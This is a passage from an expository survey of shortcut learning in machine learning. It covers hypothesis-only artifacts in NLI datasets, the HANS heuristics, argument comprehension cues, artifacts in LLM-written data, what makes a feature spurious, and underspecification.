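Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It classifies a sentence by the words and pairs of neighboring words in it. Inference is impossible without the premise, so if the dataset had no artifacts, the classifier should have scored about the same as always guessing the most common label.

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
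|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The last row is a kind of out-of-distribution test, because its premises come from sources absent from the training data. The new sources hardly affected the classifier's performance, because crowd workers still wrote the hypotheses in the same way and the artifacts remained.

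No single word accounts for these scores, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare. The length of the hypothesis also helped models predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

The result shows that a program could do well on these tests without inference. It doesn't show that the leading models, which read both sentences, worked that way. To examine them, the researchers divided each test set in two. The examples that fastText had labeled correctly became the easy set, and the ones it had got wrong became the hard set. They then tested three leading models on both:

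| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI columns are for the same kinds of text as in training.)

DIIN, the best of the three models, scored about 21 points lower on the hard part of SNLI than on the easy part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated their ability.

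However, 72.7% is also much too high for a model that relied only on artifacts. The hard set consists entirely of examples that fastText got wrong, so a model using exactly the same cues would score zero there, and random guessing would score about a third. FastText surely missed some artifacts. When Proebsting and Poliak (2025) repeated the exercise on part of the data in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a stronger classifier that also used only the hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI. That is only a few points better than fastText, too small a gain to explain DIIN's score on the hard set, so DIIN must often have used the premise.

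It is also hard to say how much of the 21-point gap comes from artifacts. Some easy examples may simply be easier to understand, and some hard ones may have doubtful labels. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI errors by a much larger model and found all of them open to interpretation to some degree. Gururangan and colleagues' observation that the models got most of their correct answers from the easy set is weak evidence, because that set contains two thirds of SNLI's test examples. Even a perfect model would get two thirds of its correct answers there, and DIIN got about 72% of its correct answers there.

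Throwing out the easy examples can create new artifacts. If someone removes the contradictions that contain "no", the remaining sentences with "no" will mostly be neutral or entailed, so a model can use the word to rule out contradiction. The filter would also discard examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. The individual examples aren't wrong, but some words occur too often with one label, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the words across the labels instead.

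### HANS and the three heuristics

In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A model that reads both sentences can use this overlap as a cue for entailment, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using it, and described three rules of thumb that a model might learn:

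- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. This rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

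Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three fit MultiNLI's training data well:

| Heuristic | Training cases that support it | Training cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts in each row include the rows below it. The 261 contradicting cases are even weaker evidence against the heuristics than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut for these, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and keep the first one for everything else. All the cases together are only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a model could get nearly all of its training data right even if it got every one of them wrong.

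McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the heuristics give the right answer exactly half the time. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where the hypothesis follows from the premise and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in total. The sentences are about people such as doctors, actors and judges, and the researchers chose words that kept them plausible, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. Because contradiction and neutrality were often hard to tell apart in these sentences, they combined both under the label "non-entailment".

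They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The first, Decomposable Attention, has no information about word order. ESIM reads sentences in sequence, and SPINN uses a diagram of their grammar. The fourth was BERT, at that time one of the best language models, which had learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned it on MultiNLI. The ranges below cover the three heuristics:

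| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

The models answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. BERT's average over the whole test comes to about 55%, close to the 50% that a program would get by always giving that answer. This matters when reading later studies, many of which report only the overall score. (Copies of BERT that differ only in random details of their training also vary a lot on HANS, for reasons that belong with the question of what training selects.)

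BERT's failures were uneven. These are its scores on the fifteen kinds of example where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

| Premise | Hypothesis | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap* | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
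| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| *Subsequence* | | |
| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
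| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| *Constituent* | | |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
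| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |

The first row is the most striking because swapping the subject and object is about the simplest way to change who did what. Other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which it could hardly do without some information about which noun is the subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT had the grammatical information but did not learn from MultiNLI how to use it for inference.

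Some HANS sentences are difficult for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. The heuristics probably don't explain the crowd workers' errors, because they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), while BERT's errors were nearly all on cases where it didn't follow.

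### Adding the missing examples

If the training data caused the problem, adding examples that contradict the heuristics should help. McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new sentences from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The model without word order still failed many of the lexical overlap cases, as one would expect.

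A perfect score on sentences from familiar templates is not very informative, since BERT could have memorized the templates. So the researchers also trained it with some kinds of example left out and tested it on those. The results were mixed:

| Kind of example left out | Hypothesis follows? | BERT trained on MultiNLI | BERT with the other HANS examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | No | 0% | 100% |
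| "Probably the artists saw…" | No | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised…" | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran…" | No | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran…" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| Passive sentence, roles confused | No | 0% | 0% |
| Passive sentence, roles correct | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The adverbs are a real success, since BERT mostly treated "probably" and "certainly" correctly without having seen either in the added examples. It also got "unless" right, but only by rejecting hypotheses taken from this kind of clause whether or not they followed. It had started to do this for "because" as well, where it was wrong, as the row below "unless" shows.

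BERT did even worse on passive sentences. The researchers left out one kind of passive at a time, so the training data still contained the other. The added examples removed one shortcut, but BERT apparently learned another, which was to give every passive premise the label that the remaining passives had. It got every example of the missing kind wrong.

The training did help somewhat outside HANS. On short comparative sentences from a different dataset, BERT's accuracy when the hypothesis didn't follow rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.

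### Argument comprehension

The argument reasoning comprehension task requires more knowledge of the world than HANS does. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is an assumption that connects a reason to a claim, as "it is bad to get wet" connects "it is raining" to "you should take an umbrella". In the task, one of the two supports the claim, while the other would make the reason support the opposite claim. The program has to choose the first. For example:

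- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
- **Right warrant:** Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- **Wrong warrant:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports the surprising result that BERT scored 77% on this task, three points below the average for people without training in it (79.8%). People with training averaged 90.9%. The 77% was the best of 20 runs, and the median run scored 71.2%, so the three-point gap understates how far BERT typically fell below human performance. Still, only one system in an earlier competition had exceeded 60%.

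Niven and Kao suspected that the wording of the warrants gave away the answer. The strongest single cue they found was "not". In 64% of all items it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. On the test items alone, it was right only 52% of the time, barely above chance. "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's score, though retellings sometimes suggest that it does. Niven and Kao also found cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT could learn subtler combinations.

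Next, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, which leaves no argument to understand. Its best run still scored 71%. With the reason added it reached 75%, and with the claim added instead, 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. The sum is suggestive at best, since it assumes that gains from separate experiments add up and uses only the best runs. (What such input-removal tests can prove is a question for the discussion of detection methods.)

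Niven and Kao's final experiment is more convincing. They made a second copy of each item with the claim negated. The task is designed so that the wrong warrant would support the opposite claim, which makes it the right warrant in the copy. In the copy of the example above, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is unchanged, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

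Every pair of warrants then appears twice, with opposite answers. A program that uses only the warrants must make the same choice both times, so it scores exactly 50%, however subtle the cues it uses. Using the reason as well doesn't help, because it is the same in both copies. To do better, a program has to use the claim.

BERT, trained on the original items and tested on the balanced set, scored 53% in its best run and about 50% on average. Niven and Kao conclude that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for this model, which was trained on 1,210 items full of cues, but the experiment doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data. When they also trained it on balanced items, it scored above chance. They attribute this to cues that the balancing had not removed, in how the words of the claims and warrants go together.

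In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an article in The Gradient, Benjamin Heinzerling called this a textbook case of the Clever Hans effect. He recommended that researchers describe results on a new dataset as performance on that dataset, rather than on the task it is meant to represent, until they have checked the dataset for simple cues.

### How larger models do on these tests

These results all describe models from 2019 or earlier. Larger models do much better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with instructions but no training on MultiNLI and no worked examples. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 scored 75% on HANS, and BERT scored 52% when Min and colleagues retrained it. GPT-4o's HANS score is above the crowd workers' 76% but well below the linguists' score.

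The same study shows why a better overall score doesn't always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model more likely to answer that the hypothesis doesn't follow. This tendency improves accuracy on HANS, where the sentences in each pair look similar, but reduces it elsewhere.

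Developers rarely report scores on inference tests, so it is hard to say how the best models of 2026 would do. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that, among the release papers for major language models, only GPT-3's included an inference benchmark. They tested six Llama and Mistral models that had been trained on general text but not to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS without worked examples and much better with a few, and the larger ones generally beat the smaller ones. The researchers also searched the training text of two Llama-style models they had trained themselves and found almost no HANS sentences, which makes it less likely that large models succeed by memorizing the test.

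Smaller models still have trouble with HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, about the same as BERT. Fine-tuning on a limited amount of MultiNLI data can also leave a newer model with the old weakness. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned this way was right on 39.2% of the HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and a Qwen model was right on 45.1%. BERT averaged about 12% on those examples, so both models did better, but they still gave the answer that the heuristics predict more than half the time.

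A related test checks whether models judge an argument by its logic or by the plausibility of its conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked 14 models to judge similar arguments. Six judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. The answers of two small Llama models matched the believability of the conclusion better than the validity of the argument, which suggests that the models were using plausibility as a shortcut.

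### Artifacts in examples that models write

Developers increasingly use language models to write training and test examples, because they are cheaper and faster than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to know whether this gets rid of the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with fastText. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, give the accuracy for each writer:

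| Who wrote the hypotheses | Label guessed from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models' hypotheses contained far stronger clues to the correct label than the crowd workers' did. The models also tended to repeat phrases. Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool", and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the data it generated. Roughly a third of GPT-4's 44,543 contradictions mention swimming. Mistral repeated "sitting on a bench" in much the same way.

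Careless labeling doesn't explain these scores. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of the crowd workers' labels in SNLI. Someone checking GPT-4's examples one at a time would therefore have found little wrong with them.

GPT-4 also shared some of the crowd workers' habits. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses correctly guessed the labels of 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of new human ones. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have copied SNLI, since its sentences had few words in common with the human versions. The shared instructions may partly explain the similar habits, since several of the give-away words appear in the prompt's example.

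The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI had a large pool of writers, whereas a single model wrote each new dataset. The instructions also told the crowd workers not to reuse the same sentence, but a model that handles each caption separately has no access to the sentences it wrote earlier. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, did no filtering, and tested models that are now old. They also didn't measure how much these artifacts would harm a model trained on the data, and they cite research showing that models trained on inference data still use the premise.

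Some makers of new datasets now check for this problem themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The models seem to have answered from a prompt, without training on the benchmark's hypotheses. If so, the check rules out obvious give-aways such as "not", but it could miss subtler patterns peculiar to the dataset. fastText and BERT could learn such patterns because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples.

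## When is a predictive feature the wrong reason?

Developers can rarely state in full which features they intended a model to use, yet researchers call particular features "spurious" with some confidence. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers to find out what standard researchers use. Statisticians use "spurious" for correlations that aren't causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on causation. The other reasons for calling a feature spurious were that it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not what a person would use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

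Calling a feature irrelevant mostly restates the problem, because someone still has to decide what is relevant. Instability, causation and human practice are more definite standards. The table applies a simple version of each to the horse tag, the hospital, the word "not", and the grass behind a cow. (Image classifiers often fail to recognize a cow on a beach, Geirhos and colleagues note, because most of the cows in their training photographs stood on grass.)

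| Feature | Does its link with the label break elsewhere? | Would changing it alone change the true label? | Would a competent person use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag on a horse picture | Yes | No | No |
| Grass behind a cow | Yes, on a beach | No | A little |
| Hospital an X-ray came from | Yes, at other hospitals | No, if the label means disease | Yes, as background information |
| "Not" in a hypothesis | Yes, outside crowdsourced data | Often | Yes, together with the premise |

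Only the tag is wrong by all three standards.

### Links that break

Ye and colleagues treat a predictive feature as the wrong reason when its link with the label is unstable. The word "not" is such a feature because, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), its link with contradiction does not hold in text that people produce under more natural conditions than crowd work.

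It is hard to decide which changes in the data a feature must remain predictive under. Bell and Wang point out that no rule holds under every possible change, so requiring complete stability would make every feature spurious. Even the shape of a horse would no longer predict the label "horse" in a collection of toy horses labeled "toy". Researchers usually require stability under "natural" or "real-world" shifts instead, but they still have to decide whether that means photographs from another city or from another continent.

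For a model that will only ever work at the hospitals it trained on, the hospital is arguably a legitimate clue. Doctors also take into account how common a disease is among their patients. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the X-ray's appearance occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Suppose that a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had the label, the odds go from 0.52 to 2.6, which is a probability of 72%. At NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, they go from 0.012 to 0.061, or about 6%. A program that gave both patients the same probability would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

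This defense is limited. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor choose which of two patients there to see first, because it multiplies both patients' odds by the same amount. The rates in the training data also partly reflected how liberally each hospital's X-rays were labeled, so a network could be learning reporting habits as well as the frequency of disease. Using a model at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Scanners can differ between departments, as they did at Mount Sinai, and a scanner that is a good clue to disease might stop being one if it were moved to another ward.

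Some correlations are stable but still unwanted. A chest drain may indicate a collapsed lung at every hospital, but it doesn't help detect the condition in untreated patients, who don't have a drain yet. Bell and Wang give an example from software that detects abusive messages. Much online abuse mentions minority groups, so such mentions predict abuse fairly reliably. But a model that relies on them will also flag harmless messages in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

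### Changing one thing at a time

Under the causal standard, a feature is the wrong reason if changing it alone would not change the true label. For example, a photograph of a Ferrari still shows a car after a tag is pasted onto it, so the tag is the wrong reason to label the photograph "horse".

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it would mean for a model to ignore such a feature. Let Z be the thing that shouldn't matter, such as whether a picture has a tag, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

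f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. In other words, its output stays the same whatever happens to Z. The definition does not determine what should go in the place of Z. Veitch and colleagues call that "a problem-specific judgement" and leave it to the analyst. A film's genre, for instance, may or may not be a reasonable thing to use in predicting how much a reviewer liked it.

The causal standard, applied carelessly, would rule out evidence doctors rely on. Erasing the shadow from an X-ray wouldn't cure the patient's pneumonia, so the shadow fails the test just as the hospital's metal token does. Here the disease causes the shadow, whereas in other tasks the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that when the label causes the input, one can instead ask whether changing the label would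 change the feature. Curing the pneumonia would clear the shadow but leave the token. This reversed test still doesn't rule out the chest drain, because the patient would not have had a drain without the disease.

There is some evidence that ignoring the right Z makes a model more dependable. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful, using data in which the label matched the review's sentiment only 30% of the time. On test data where the two matched 80% of the time, ordinary BERT did worse than chance. Versions trained to be less sensitive to sentiment held up better when the data changed, but did somewhat worse on data like the training set.

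Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even if detail makes reviews helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best invariant model does not always have the best worst-case performance.

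A feature can be good evidence for an answer without having any causal effect on it. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, which both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, even though lighting up a beach would not move the sea. Grass is a weaker form of the same kind of evidence that an image shows a cow. Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but cope much better than the networks do when those surroundings are missing. The cow classifier's fault therefore seems to be that it relied too heavily on grass, not that it used grass at all.

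### Can one word be the right reason?

"Not" is the hardest of the four features because it can predict the answers in a badly made test and also changes what sentences mean. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. If there are two labels, each should be equally likely given any word.

Gardner and colleagues object even to the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews when it appears in a test that is supposed to show whether a machine understands language. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader uses the whole context. They concede that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation. Whether the word is a good reason for a prediction therefore depends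 on what the model is for.

Their condition is very hard to meet. Suppose that "amazing" comes to a writer's mind equally often in positive and negative examples, but that the writer rejects a fraction r of the negative ones. For every positive example, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive examples is

1 / (2 − r)

If the writer rejects a tenth of the negative examples, 52.6% of the remaining examples are positive. Collecting more examples in the same way does not change this bias but makes it easier to detect. With 100 examples of the word, nobody could reliably distinguish 52.6% from 50%, but with 10,000 the difference is more than five standard errors.

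Gardner and colleagues found statistically detectable links between many words in SNLI and particular labels. For example, "for" and "to" were linked to the neutral label, and "there" and "near" to entailment. The researchers also tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words with no sentence around them. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly linked to that label than when it was weakly linked.

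Eisenstein replies that the condition treats different kinds of words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review if the reviewers like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He therefore distinguishes informativeness (whether a word predicts the label on its own) from invariance (whether the label stays the same when the word changes).

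Whether a feature is informative doesn't determine whether changing it would change the label. The word "pizza" is informative, but the label is invariant to it. The reverse can also happen. If a dataset had equal numbers of reviews saying the food "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", half of the negated reviews would be positive, and so would half of those with "delicious". Neither the negation nor the adjective would be informative by itself, yet changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Gardner's condition requires this exact balance, which real writing almost never has.

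Eisenstein would focus on removing words like "pizza", which help predict the label even though changing them doesn't change it. This still gives no reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious", since both affect the sentiment. He concludes that defining a spurious feature requires knowledge of the particular task. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds the practical objection that balancing a dataset too thoroughly discards meaningful information.

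*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes "not" as often necessary for the right answer but rarely sufficient, which seems to me the most useful description. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it will not grow. With "not" blanked out, a reader can't tell whether the sentences contradict each other. A good model's answer should therefore depend on the word, but it is a mistake for the model to answer "contradiction" regardless of the premise.

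That mistake is harder to test for than reliance on a tag, because the tester has to keep the suspect feature and change something else, and that change may add its own difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap. On examples where the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, BERT got only 12.9% right in HANS, but it got 82.5% right in MultiNLI when more than 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. Its failure on HANS must therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar grammar as well as the overlap.

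### Features that people cannot see

No competent person would identify a horse by a copyright tag, so the tag is a wrong reason if we judge features by human practice. This standard is less helpful when a model can detect something that people can't.

Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers make these errors because they use real patterns in the data that are invisible to people. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as glitches.

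In their terms, a feature f is a number computed from an image x. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robust when that average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not after such changes.

To test the idea, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they took a picture of a dog, chose the label "cat" at random, and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat. They then added the altered picture to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. A person would think that nearly all of this training set was mislabeled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with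 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they gave every picture in a given class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

These results are strong evidence that invisible patterns can help classify new photographs. It is less clear how widely useful the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) measured their usefulness under four kinds of training, including some that don't use labels. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features scored 0.307 in their worst case and the robust ones 0.791, although the two had scored about the same on the measure Ilyas and colleagues used. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use patterns in the data from those that exploit blind spots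 in a particular network, both of which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

Requiring a model to use only the features people use would rule out every other pattern, including any that might improve a diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. People also don't all use the same features. Bell and Wang note that most research on perception has tested people in Western, industrialized countries, and that some findings differ substantially elsewhere.

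In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern people can't check by eye may be a real property of the object, random noise, or an artifact, which is something useful for prediction that the process of observation has created. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is in a photographed scene, but it comes from the camera's lens. Similarly, during a stay in Germany, Buckner got visual migraines only when he cycled through a particular forest on sunny days, so a migraine was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

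A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of color receptor and can see markings on plumage that looks plain to us. Buckner proposes checking whether intervening on the pattern changes anything else. Treating the migraine would not alter the forest. But if chemists could use a pattern that a network had found in proteins to make a protein fold as they wanted, that would be good evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner warns that this test may be too strict for some sciences. By this test, the invisible traces that identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken look like artifacts, since removing them from the image would not change the patient's lungs.

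Even so, what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams, for example, wanted lens flares in his *Star Trek* film.

### Writing the intention down

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to buy a pneumonia detector and has to state in the contract what counts as detecting pneumonia for the right reasons.

If the contract requires stability, the buyers must list the hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient the detector must handle, and say how much the disease rate may change. The contract then protects them only against the changes they anticipated.

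A causal requirement needs a list of what the detector must ignore and some knowledge of how each item came to be associated with the disease. The metal token clearly belongs on the list. Beam direction is harder to decide because it is real evidence that someone is seriously ill but isn't specific to pneumonia, so the buyers have to decide whether the detector may use it.

Anyone who requires the detector to work as a radiologist does needs an account of what radiologists look for, and has to decide what to do if the detector finds a sign that no radiologist knows about. Buckner's test could help, but it would take new experiments rather than another look at the training data.

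The buyers could let the hospital count as legitimate evidence by asking for two numbers: how strongly the lungs in the image suggest pneumonia, and how common pneumonia is at that hospital. Doctors could combine the two with Bayes' rule and update the second when the rate changed. This works only if the first number doesn't already depend on the hospital, which is hard to ensure because most regions of an X-ray are enough to identify the hospital.

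## Why does training select a shortcut when the intended rule is available?

Training can lead to a shortcut in two ways. In the first, the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does, so training that minimizes errors should find it. Repairing the model then lowers its score on the ordinary test, because it has to give up the better predictor. In the second, both rules fit the training data perfectly and nothing in the data favors either one, so switching to the intended rule need not reduce accuracy.

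### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels using two features, which are independent of each other once the label is fixed. The intended feature matches the label in 85% of cases and the accidental one in 95%. The most accurate way to combine them is to let each vote for a label with a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

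intended feature: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

accidental feature: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

The features disagree in 18.5% of cases. The accidental feature has the larger weight, so the optimal rule follows it every time. On the training data that is a good policy, since the accidental feature is right in 77% of the disagreements. The intended feature affects the classifier's confidence but never changes its answer. The cost appears only when the accidental feature stops matching the label:

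| Rule | Training data | Accidental feature becomes random | Accidental feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the training data | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Intended feature alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

No error occurred in training, so more examples of the same kind or a better training procedure would only bring the classifier closer to this rule. Better evidence of the intended kind would help, because two independent features that are each right 85% of the time have a combined weight of 3.47 and can outweigh the accidental one when they agree.

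D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call failures of this kind structural. They cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs would have to use the ink. The hospital was a similar cue in the pooled chest X-rays.

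### When both rules fit

The stars-and-moons network was in a different position, because location and shape both fit its training images perfectly. Let P be the distribution that the training data come from, and let the loss ℓ be the penalty for giving the output f(x) when the right label is y. The expected loss of a rule f is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], averaged over examples from P

and the problem arises when two rules f and g satisfy

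R(f) = R(g), but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some inputs x that P does not produce

Neither training nor an in-distribution test can distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data.

One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, infections at first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions therefore fit case numbers from the first weeks equally well. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with less than 5% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, its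 forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

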